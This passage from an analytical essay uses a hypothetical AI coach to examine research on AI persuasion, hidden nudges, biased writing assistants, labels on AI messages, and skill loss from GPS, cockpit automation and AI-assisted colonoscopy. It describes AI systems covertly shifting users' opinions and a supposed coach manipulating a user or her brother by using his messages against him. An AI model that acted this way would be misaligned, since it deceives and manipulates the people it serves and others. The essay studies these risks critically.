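The AI was often persuasive, but adding manipulative tactics usually made little difference. Appeals to guilt or fear may even have backfired, since people were less likely to change their minds in conversations that included them. People were more likely to change their minds when the AI cast doubt on their sources or maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and the AI may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. If guilt does backfire, a coach that exaggerated the distress of Nadia's brother might make her more determined to send the angry message.

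The counts of tactics are also rough. The model that counted them was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but on a set with many borderline cases it matched human judgements only 57 per cent of the time. When experts labelled a small sample of the harder cases, they agreed only slightly with the model and no better than chance with the lay raters. People evidently find it hard to agree on what counts as manipulation, even with written definitions.

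King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. A continuous coach could be more influential than the AI in these studies, because Nadia's coach has months of data about what influences her, while participants had one conversation with a system that did not know them.

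Counting tactics in conversation would also miss some of what the coach does on the bus. The silent delay involves no argument, and the coach could recommend the paid gift service without using any of the eight tactics. Both would be wrong because of what Nadia doesn't know. The participants didn't know about the AI's goal either. In the investment study, they gave it an average of 3.8 out of 5 when rating whether its main priority was to help them reach the best decision for themselves.

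## Whether it matters that the guidance is hidden

In studies of defaults, writing assistants and labelled messages, telling people about a hidden influence has usually made less difference than one might expect. If the influence works only because nobody notices it, disclosure should remove it.

Guidance can be hidden in three ways. Nadia may not know that a coach is acting, for instance if her messaging app started ranking its suggested replies by how well they calm people down without disclosing it. She may know about the coach but not notice a particular nudge, such as offering the conciliatory wording first. Or she may be fully aware of the guidance while her brother, who reads the resulting messages, is not. If she is notified only when she sets up the coach, she will know that it exists but not when it is steering her, and her brother will still not know about it.

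### Telling people about a default

Most of the experiments concern defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that such techniques "work best in the dark". Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* (2015) with hypothetical advance directives, documents in which people state what treatment they would want if they were dying and could not speak for themselves. For each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, some forms already had the answer that prolonged life ticked, and others the answer that favoured comfort. Some participants learned about the default before they filled in the form and others only afterwards.

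Without a warning, 46.9 per cent of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2 per cent when prolonging life was the default, a gap of about 17 percentage points. With a warning, the gap was about 10 points, so the warning seems to have removed around two-fifths of the effect. The people who learned about the default only afterwards then filled in a second form with nothing ticked, and the gap was still 11 points.

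People who read the warning also learned that other people's forms had the opposite answers ticked, so they had no reason to treat the ticks as advice. Neil Levy defends nudges by arguing that a sensible person can take a default as a recommendation, but that therefore doesn't explain the 10 points that remained. A firm opinion seems to have protected people better than the warning did. More than three-quarters chose comfort as their overall goal, whichever answer the form had ticked. But a firm opinion may not always protect people, because defaults shifted even overall goals in an earlier study with seriously ill patients.

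In the working-paper version of *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and let them decide how much of it to donate to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission permits. Most of the students saw a button for giving €8, some with a note about it and some without.

| What the students saw | Average gift |
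|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 |
| €8 default, no note | €3.24 |
| Default, with a note that it might influence them | €2.49 |
| Default, with a note that it was meant to encourage higher gifts | €2.92 |
| Default, with both notes | €2.85 |

The four groups with a default did not differ significantly from one another, and the notes also had no significant influence in the version published in 2018. But each group in Rotterdam had only about 40 students. In this sample, the default's effect was almost 50% smaller with the note about influence, and the study was too small to show whether that was due to chance.

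*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications and found that people followed disclosed nudges slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. That advantage may not be real. It disappeared in the studies that also had a group with no nudge, and different corrections for unpublished results put it anywhere from just below zero to 0.40. Some of the disclosures also asked people to help the researchers, which is itself a nudge. The pooled studies do support the conclusion that disclosing a default does not reliably weaken it. However, about 88 per cent of the comparisons involve defaults, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory, so the findings may not apply to an AI coach speaking in Nadia's ear.

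It is also unclear how much the disclosures informed people. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews this literature and finds few cases in which disclosure weakened a nudge. In one, disclosure cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 per cent. But in several studies, only around half of participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure's content. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed unaided that an option was preselected, and a message pointing this out raised the figure only to almost 60 per cent. In another study, 71 per cent of students noticed a default without being told about it.

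These experiments therefore compare people who received a notice with people who did not, rather than people who noticed the nudge with people who missed it. A continuous coach would widen the gap between being told about a nudge and noticing it. If Nadia heard the coach's reasons through her earpiece 40 times a day, she would probably stop listening to them within a week, even though the coach would still be disclosing everything.

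### Writing with a biased assistant

A default is at least visible on the form, whereas a writing assistant can influence someone without appearing to offer her a choice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Those with the assistant did not know that the researchers had set it to argue for one side.

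People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favour as those who wrote alone. Their opinions moved too, with 45 per cent calling social media good for society in a survey afterwards, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. An assistant that argued against social media moved people in the opposite direction.

Few of them noticed. Only 10 per cent of people who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. So Nadia might be slowest to notice a bias that matches her own. If she already suspects that her brother is selfish, a coach biased towards that view will seem perceptive to her.

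Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the task, so they inferred the shift by comparing groups. A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, did measure them beforehand. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while the assistant suggested phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's than those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. It was also larger than among people who only read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, so the arguments alone do not explain it.

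In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants' opinions again shifted towards the assistant's side, while those of people without an assistant did not. Most of those who had seen biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News Explores' *Sneaky*.

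This time the researchers also warned some people before the task that the suggestions were biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, which surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

One possible explanation is that people infer what they think partly from what they have just written. A warning might make Nadia more sceptical of the assistant, but not of her own sentences. Williams-Ceci mentions this explanation along with two others, and the experiments were not designed to test which was right. They also measured only short-term effects and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. They leave open whether a year with a coach would multiply the shift or whether people would get used to the coach's slant and discount it.

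Warnings do work in some settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Telling people how often the AI was wrong, or just that it could be wrong, made them copy fewer of its mistakes. Perhaps the results differ from those for opinions on the death penalty because a classification has a right answer that people can check for themselves. In the third experiment, the warning helped people once they were working alone, but it did not stop them following bad suggestions while the AI was assisting. That limit matters for continuous coaching like Nadia's, where the AI is nearly always assisting.

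### Labels on AI-made messages

A label is the simplest form of disclosure, and the European Union's AI Act requires one on some AI-generated content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, others saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

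On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the label did not significantly change the messages' effect. Compared with no label, the best estimate of its effect was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way. The label could therefore have reduced the messages' effect by up to about a fifth without the study detecting it, but a much larger reduction is unlikely. Calling the AI an "expert" may also have given it some authority. The data come from July 2024, and people's reactions to AI may have changed since.

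Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the label had little effect because the messages relied on evidence, which people find credible whoever presents it. Results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) fit this explanation. Its *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments in which more than 76,000 people talked about politics with AI models. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence helped much more, making the AI 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade.

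If this also holds for coaching, much of a coach's influence would come from what it openly tells Nadia, and less from secret knowledge of her weaknesses. That is somewhat reassuring, although, as with Google DeepMind's studies, a coach would know Nadia far better than the AI knew the participants. But the techniques that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. A label showing who was speaking wouldn't help Nadia judge whether the claims were true, which is what she would mainly need to know.

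### Honesty without control

People may still follow guidance after it is disclosed because they don't mind it, so an effect that survives disclosure doesn't show that they are helpless against influence they can see. A student who learns that the €8 button is there to protect the climate may think that is a good cause and press it. If the coach tells Nadia that it puts the calmer wording first because of her resolution in January, she may be glad and send it, in which case disclosure has given her control and she has used it to agree. The people who ignored the label in the policy study may also have been reasonable, since a good argument is still good when an AI makes it.

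The experiments on advance directives and biased assistants are harder to explain this way. In both, the researchers chose which way to influence participants, who had no reason to want to be influenced in that direction. People who knew that an answer had been ticked arbitrarily still leaned towards it, and people who knew that the assistant was biased still shifted towards its view. These experiments are better evidence that knowing about an influence does not always let someone correct for it. To correct for it, Nadia would have to know how much it had changed her opinion, and she can't know what she would have thought without it.

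Susser and colleagues include hiddenness in their definition of manipulation, and they may be right that hiding an influence wrongs people. But if disclosed influence often works about as well as hidden influence, hiding it does not explain its power, and a coach that announces every push could still steer Nadia almost as effectively as one that announces none.

Disclosure is still worth having. Nadia can't switch off a coach she has never heard of, or ask why it favours one travel company if she doesn't know that it does. Journalists and regulators can examine a disclosed practice even if users ignore the notice. Disclosure also seldom weakens a nudge much, so a maker can rarely justify secrecy by arguing that disclosure would ruin a helpful feature. But these benefits come later, when people use the information to compare products, change settings or complain. To keep control while she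 is writing, Nadia needs something different, such as a coach that waits until she has written her own draft. Williams-Ceci's team similarly wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion to have any effect, but has not yet tested this.

### The person who has no coach

Nadia's brother has none of these options. He can't change the settings of a device he doesn't know about, and he takes any slant in the coach's wording for his sister's opinion. Jakesch and colleagues call the influence of a biased writing assistant *latent persuasion*, and it passes through the writer to her readers.

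The effect on him may well be pleasant. In 2023, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues reported randomised experiments on the short replies that messaging apps suggest. With suggested replies, people wrote faster and used more positive language, and conversation partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people judged a partner more harshly if they suspected that the partner was using suggested replies. The suspicion may not have caused the harsh judgement, since someone who finds a partner cold may start to suspect a machine. If the suspicion did cause it, Nadia would benefit from using the coach and from keeping quiet about it.

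Nadia's brother probably couldn't tell from the text whether the coach had helped her. In the policy study, an AI wrote every message, but among people who saw no label, 39 per cent thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. People will therefore often suspect the wrong person. If Nadia one day thinks of a kind sentence by herself, her brother may credit the coach.

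It is less clear whether Nadia wrongs her brother by not telling him she had help. People have always had help with difficult letters. If a friend had read her draft and told her to cut the second paragraph, few of us would think her brother had a right to know. Nadia chose to send the calm message and is responsible for it. It also spared him an insult she would have regretted.

However, a message between siblings is also evidence about the person who sent it. Nadia's brother reads the calm wording and concludes that she has calmed down, or that she took some trouble over him, so he may decide he needn't ring their mother tonight. If Nadia is still furious, her coach helped to cause his mistake. We can learn little about this case from the label experiments, because a policy argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, while an apology that took no effort is worth less to the person who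 receives it, even if every word is the same.

A reasonable test is whether the help leads him to believe something false that matters to how he treats her. Correcting her spelling passes, and so does helping her say more calmly that she is hurt and wants him to visit on Sunday, because that is true. A message saying that she completely understands, when she doesn't, would fail even if she had written it herself. The coach makes such messages easy to write at a moment when she might otherwise have told him the truth, though badly.

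The test misses another way Nadia's brother could be wronged. Suppose the coach has learned from two years of his messages that he gives in whenever someone mentions their late father, and it tells Nadia to mention him. Even if everything she writes is sincere, her brother is dealing with a system that has analysed his messages without his knowledge, and he has no similar help in answering. A friend on the bus might also know about their father, but would not have compared every reply her brother ever sent. The use of his own words against him is a stronger reason for telling him than the borrowed wording is.

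Constant disclosure could also harm what *AI-Mediated Self* calls "relational capacity". A label on every message would remind Nadia's brother each time that he might not be hearing from her. She could instead tell him once that she uses a coach when she is angry, and that it sees what he writes. He could then read her messages with that in mind, or opt out in the only way he can, by asking her to take the earpiece out when they talk.

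## Skill loss from GPS and cockpit automation

After two years with the coach, Nadia may find it harder than before to keep her temper when she talks to her brother without the earpiece. AI coaches are too new for anyone to have followed their users for that long. But drivers have relied on GPS for about two decades, and airline pilots have worked with computers that fly and navigate for even longer. Both groups sometimes have to manage without these systems, so researchers can check which skills they have kept.

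### What would show that a skill has faded

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test, which is to take the help away and see what remains, is useful but also needs a measurement from before the help began. Suppose Nadia stood by 60 of every 100 messages she wrote in anger before she got the coach, but only 52 after she used it for a year and switched it off. A researcher who tested her only at the end could not tell her apart from someone who had always scored 52.

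Even with both scores, we could not conclude that the coach caused Nadia's decline. She may have had a bad year or become bored with the test. If the scores of similar people without a coach fell from 60 to 56 over the same year, the coach probably accounts for about 4 of the 8 points she lost.

Good evidence of deskilling therefore requires measuring people's unassisted performance before and after a long period of use, and comparing them with people who went without the tool. Ideally, researchers assign the tool at random, because people who choose a coach may already differ from those who don't. People who have used the tool from the start have no earlier skill to lose, but they may fail to develop the skill at all. This is called never-skilling, and it would show up as slower learning than in the comparison group.

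### GPS and the sense of direction

Much of the research on GPS measures how much people learn about a place while a device guides them through it, rather than whether they lose navigation skills. In a 2008 study, Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes. Those who used GPS drew the routes less accurately afterwards than those who had first been shown the way by an experimenter. The GPS users had learned less about those routes, but they might still have been able to learn a new route well without GPS.

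*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. People who used GPS more tended to know less about their surroundings (r = −.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (r = −.25). The correlation between GPS use and wayfinding (choosing and following a route to a destination) was +.07 and not significant. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −.28 and +.41.

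Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that two measures have in common. For GPS use, that share is about 3 per cent with knowledge of the surroundings and about 6 per cent with sense of direction. Links this weak could still matter across millions of drivers, but they are of very little use for predicting any one driver's abilities.

None of these figures measures the loss of a skill. Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS, so the +.07 reflects the device more than what its users can do without it. The studies measured sense of direction with questionnaires. Knowledge of the surroundings is closer to a measure of skill loss, but many of those studies, like Ishikawa's, tested what people had learned on one guided trip. Miola and colleagues also rated 69 per cent of the studies at moderate or high risk of bias.

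The larger problem is reverse causation. People who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS, so heavy users would be worse navigators on average even if GPS did not affect anyone's sense of direction.

The results for knowledge of the surroundings fit this explanation fairly well. All five correlational studies found that heavier GPS users did worse. Of the six experiments, in which researchers decided who got GPS, two found that it reduced what people learned, two found an improvement on at least one measure, and two found no difference. But most of the experiments were far too short for a skill to fade, so they can't rule out a slow loss. Miola and colleagues suspect that poor navigators use GPS more and get worse as a result. That would be the same loop that critics fear with Nadia's coach.

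### Needing GPS and using it

In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) measured how much people feel they need GPS separately from what they use it for. They had 61 people learn the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus, then point towards them from memory and place them on a blank map. People who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (r = −.34, or about 12 per cent of the variance). The correlation between performance and using turn-by-turn directions was weaker and not significant (r = −.23), and there was practically no correlation with using GPS to plan a route or check the traffic.

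If using GPS eroded the skill, we would expect actual use to predict performance at least as well as feeling dependent does. People who navigate badly would feel dependent whatever the cause. But with 61 people, the difference between −.34 and −.23 could easily be chance, so the study is only weak evidence of reverse causation.

A much larger study found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation skill. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) analysed results from 817 Americans who played the mobile game Sea Hero Quest. Players study a map, close it and steer a boat to a series of goals, and shorter routes earn better scores. Earlier work had shown that scores in the game predict how well people find their way in real places. Players who relied more on GPS travelled about as far as those who relied on it less (β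 = −0.03, p = .35), and the slight difference was in their favour.

Dolan (2024), in *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, quotes Yavuz's reasoning that if GPS were bad for us, "those who report using it the most should be worse navigators". That is reasonable, but a single test can't establish whether GPS harms navigation. Confident navigators may travel to more unfamiliar places and so use GPS more, which could hide some harm. The game also gives players a map to study, while a driver whose phone has died may have to rely on what she noticed on earlier trips.

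Most of these studies ask people to remember how much they use GPS. *Spatial Cognition in the Field* (Stieger, Volsa and colleagues, 2026) also used phones to record it, following 217 people in Canada and Australia for two weeks. Neither the recorded use of Google Maps nor people's own estimates were significantly associated with their sense of direction. However, participants again rated their own sense of direction, and two weeks is too short to see a skill change.

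The age at which people start using GPS may affect their navigation skills more than how many hours they use it. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, heavier users rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on tests of navigation. The researchers suggest that these drivers may have developed their skills before GPS was common. If so, GPS poses a greater risk to people who grow up with it, because they may never develop those skills. Topete and colleagues raise the same possibility, but it remains a guess until someone compares people who started using GPS at different ages.

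### Testing the same people twice

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) is the best-known evidence that GPS weakens navigation skills. Dahmani and Bohbot used virtual mazes to test 50 young adults who regularly drove in Montreal. In the mazes, paths spread out from a central platform, with trees, mountains and other landmarks beyond them.

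In one maze, participants saw two neighbouring paths at a time and learned which of them led to an object. Dahmani and Bohbot then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned that the object lay just to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to turn left on seeing the pyramids would often go wrong. Learning only when to turn resembles following GPS, because drivers can follow its directions without knowing where anything is.

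Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did somewhat worse on several measures, including noticing landmarks (r = −.26) and drawing maps of the mazes (r = −.22), although they learned the mazes about as quickly as other drivers. These results come from a single round of tests, so they can't show whether the heavier users had lost a skill or never had much of it.

Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the 50 participants three years later. The follow-up was unplanned, and many of the others had moved away. Among the 13, people who had used GPS for more hours since the first test had declined more, both at finding objects after the paths were paired differently (r = −.68) and at drawing the maze (r = −.52).

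These are large correlations, but with 13 people they are very uncertain. The first could plausibly be anywhere from −.91 to −.10. Dahmani and Bohbot compared 11 measures of navigation with two of GPS use, giving 22 correlations. Seven were significant, and all seven linked more GPS use to worse navigation. That is more than chance would usually produce, but the measures overlap, so a few unusual participants could have affected several results at once.

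Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS probably caused the decline. They reason that if people had used it to make up for failing skills, heavier users would also have felt their sense of direction getting worse, and they did not. This argument is weakened by the fact that people's opinion of their sense of direction was a poor guide to how well they navigated. In one maze it had no relation to performance, and in the other, people who rated their sense of direction highly learned faster but then made more mistakes. The follow-up data are also compatible with almost any correlation between GPS hours and change in self-rated sense of direction, from −.92 to +.98. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions.

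Everyone in the follow-up used GPS, so it could only compare heavier users with lighter ones. *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues, 2018) came closer to the ideal design, using a device much like those that now carry AI coaches. For three months, 17 people used smart glasses with built-in GPS for at least three hours a week, while 16 others walked around without GPS. Before and after this period, both groups explored a virtual city and then had to find their way through it with no map on the screen.

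The glasses had no significant effect on how directly people walked to their destinations or how accurately they pointed towards places. In the group with glasses, brain scans did show weaker coupling between the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, and some other areas. But the researchers call that analysis exploratory and did not correct it for the large number of connections they tested.

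The groups were so small that the study would probably have detected only a large effect. Participants also walked or cycled with the glasses on for only about 15 hours over the three months. The researchers assigned people to groups by their willingness to wear the glasses, not at random, and put those who already wore spectacles in the comparison group.

| Study | People | Tested without GPS | Before and after | Group without GPS | Result |
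|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topete and colleagues | 61 | Yes | No | No | Those who felt dependent did worse |
| Yavuz and colleagues | 817 | Yes | No | No | No link |
| Dahmani and Bohbot, first test | 50 | Yes | No | No | Heavier users did slightly worse |
| Dahmani and Bohbot, follow-up | 13 | Yes | Yes | No | Heavier users declined more |
| Fajnerová and colleagues | 33 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No effect |

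There still seems to be no larger trial that assigns GPS at random and lasts a year or more. The nearest recent study, *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026), covers a much shorter period. It randomly assigned 137 students to plan routes on paper maps with or without a pen to mark them, and then switched the conditions. This tests how people cope in the minutes after they lose an aid, whereas the worry about GPS is that people lose a skill over years of use. Florean and colleagues describe concerns about long-term harm from such aids as "currently mainly speculative".

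Heavy GPS use may weaken people's ability to navigate without it a little, especially if they never learned to, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Pilots are a better test in one respect, because they learn to fly by hand before they spend years supervising a machine. In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why those years of supervising might be a problem. Designers automate a task partly because people are unreliable, but they still rely on people to do what can't be automated, including taking over when the system fails. When that happens, something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day, but automation has left her with less practice.

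Operators of automated systems have to watch a process in which almost nothing happens, and people are bad at that. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so few chances to practise at work. She drew mainly on industrial plants and did not measure how much skill operators lost.

### Sixteen pilots without their computers

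In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took the automation away a piece at a time. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away.

The 16 pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skills, though Casner and colleagues describe these as a little rusty. All had trained thoroughly in flying by basic instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally. The pilots flew only the arrival both by hand and on autopilot, and did not do significantly worse by hand, almost never straying off course. They also made few errors in the approach. They struggled more in the busy missed approach, where they were more than 10 knots off their assigned speed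 on up to 38 per cent of attempts.

The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. An airliner's flight management computer normally stores the route, follows the aircraft's position on a map and moves on to each new leg automatically. Without it, the pilots had to navigate from radio beacons and a paper chart, which none of them still practised. Nearly all could tune the equipment and fly to the beacon, so they had not forgotten the procedure. But four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven were wrong by two nautical miles or more about where to break off the approach, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a mistake of this kind.

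Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings for those failures. The pilots nearly always said that something looked wrong, but many did not work out what. When an altimeter lagged, five of the 16 never checked the other altimeters, and all five drifted off their altitude. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, all but one pilot followed them until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots solved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others needed between four and 13. Pilots who said they practised puzzling failures in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

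About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time on full autopilot, but 7 per cent when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indicator failed (r = .76).

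Casner and colleagues think some pilots may have kept their skills by paying attention to the flight while the computer navigated. Airlines expect crews to check the computer's work, for example by making their own rough calculation of when to descend. Pilots who do this get practice on every flight that they would miss if they let their minds wander. The automation was partly meant to free pilots to follow the flight's progress, but some seem to have used that freedom for something else, as Pfeiffer's volunteers in the park wanted to.

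The explanation is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .1 to .8, even though the observed one was .56. The researchers also measured mind-wandering and errors in the same session, so the pilots whose minds wandered may have been paying less attention that day without having lost any skill over the years.

No one tested these pilots before they began using automation, or compared them with pilots who never had it, so some may always have been weak at navigating from a chart. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight, so general rustiness is unlikely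 to be the whole explanation. However, they had stopped flying altogether, while Casner's pilots were flying about 600 hours a year.

### What aviation regulators recommend

Rules on how recently a pilot must have flown already reflect this difference between skills. According to Casner and colleagues, US pilots could go almost two years without flying and still take off alone in clear weather, but only six months before flying by instruments, which demands more mental work.

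Regulators have since addressed pilots' reliance on automation. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, and the European Union's aviation safety agency gave similar advice. The FAA's 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path recommends that pilots practise flying by hand in training and on ordinary flights. It also covers training pilots to monitor the aircraft and each other. US airline pilots must also practise flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator.

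Hand flying alone may not restore what Casner's pilots had lost. If the crew turn off the autopilot but leave the navigation computer and its map running, they mostly practise hand flying itself, which is the skill pilots retain best. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they kept sharp by flying with the flight director on, which gives even less practice because this display shows the pilot which way to steer. Casner and colleagues doubt that this is enough even to maintain the habit of scanning the instruments, because the pilot only makes the control movements that the computer has worked out.

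For navigation and diagnosing failures, they suggest more frequent practice, possibly on inexpensive desktop simulators. They also suggest training pilots to follow the automation more actively, but they aren't sure this is possible, because people find it hard to keep their minds on a system that rarely fails.

### From the cockpit to the earpiece

If coaching works in the same way, the first skill Nadia loses is more likely to be keeping track of the quarrel than writing a calm sentence. She has been writing sentences since she was six, but the coach keeps track of what her brother said last week and what she promised him, and decides whether this is a moment to stop and think, before it suggests any words.

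If researchers test someone like Nadia by handing her an angry draft and asking her to improve it, she may do very well, just as the pilots could still tune a radio beacon, but they have already told her that the draft needs work. A better test would be to let her go through an ordinary week without the coach and record whether she notices which messages need a second look. The test should also include some bad advice, to see whether she checks it against what she knows or follows it as the pilots followed the faulty altimeter.

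A pilot following a flight director steers by hand but is told where to steer. Similarly, a coach that made Nadia type every word herself but told her what to say would teach her little about judging a quarrel. She would probably get better practice from deciding what was going on before the coach offered its opinion, as a crew works out the descent before looking at the computer's answer. The evidence from pilots that this kind of engagement protects a skill is only correlational, although it fits with the experiments in which people had to think before they saw an AI's advice.

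The analogy is imperfect, and some of the differences make coaching look worse. Pilots must reach a tested standard before an airline lets them use the automation, and they return to the simulator regularly throughout their careers. Nobody has tested Nadia on how she handles her brother, and if she had got the coach at 15, she might never have learned to handle him. A pilot who strays from her altitude also finds out within minutes, while Nadia could misjudge her brother for years without any warning.

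GPS users also seem to limit their own reliance on it. Topete and colleagues found that people with a good and a poor sense of direction alike reported using GPS less as a place became familiar, which gives them practice on the roads they drive most. A continuous coach keeps advising in familiar situations unless somebody designs it to stop, so it could still be coaching Nadia on how to deal with her brother, whom she has known all her life.

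Other differences are reassuring. A pilot who stops navigating from charts at work has few other occasions to do it, but Nadia deals with colleagues, neighbours and her mother every day, usually without any input from the coach. A lapse on her part also does much less harm. If she sends her brother a message she regrets, she can ring him and apologise, whereas a pilot who descends too early may crash.

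## Skill loss from clinical decision support

Hospitals can test for deskilling more directly than GPS researchers can, because they already record what their doctors find. Some hospitals introduced an AI, kept counting what their doctors found without it, and compared those counts with counts from before they had the AI. The best evidence of this kind comes from colonoscopy.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over many years. Removing adenomas helps prevent cancer, but they are easy to miss. Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, cite an analysis of patients who had two colonoscopies in a row, in which doctors had missed about a quarter of the adenomas.

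Computer-aided detection is software that analyses the camera's video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Like Nadia's coach, it signals without being asked. It does less than the coach, though, because it only shows the doctor where to look, and she still decides whether what is in the box is a polyp.

A doctor's performance at colonoscopy is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. European and American professional societies set a minimum of 25 per cent for screening colonoscopies. In a study of 136 specialists, the rate ranged from 7.4 to 52.5 per cent, and each extra percentage point was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of later cancer. AI usually raises the rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which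 the rate was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. But many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces the number of cancers.

### Before and after AI in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on and off automatically depending on the date, so the researchers could see how well doctors performed without AI while they were still using it on other days.

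The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Researchers often express such a change as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. Before AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 patients and none in 569, odds of about 0.40. Afterwards the odds were 145 to 503, or about 0.29, so the ratio is 0.73. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors and for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, and got a ratio of 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89.

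If the link between detection and cancer held here, a lasting 6-point fall in the detection rate would mean about 20 per cent more later cancers. This estimate is probably too high, because the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, as before.

The study measured the doctors' unassisted performance before and after they began using AI, but it had no comparison group of similar doctors who did not use AI during the same months. Many other things changed that winter, and any of them could have caused the decline.

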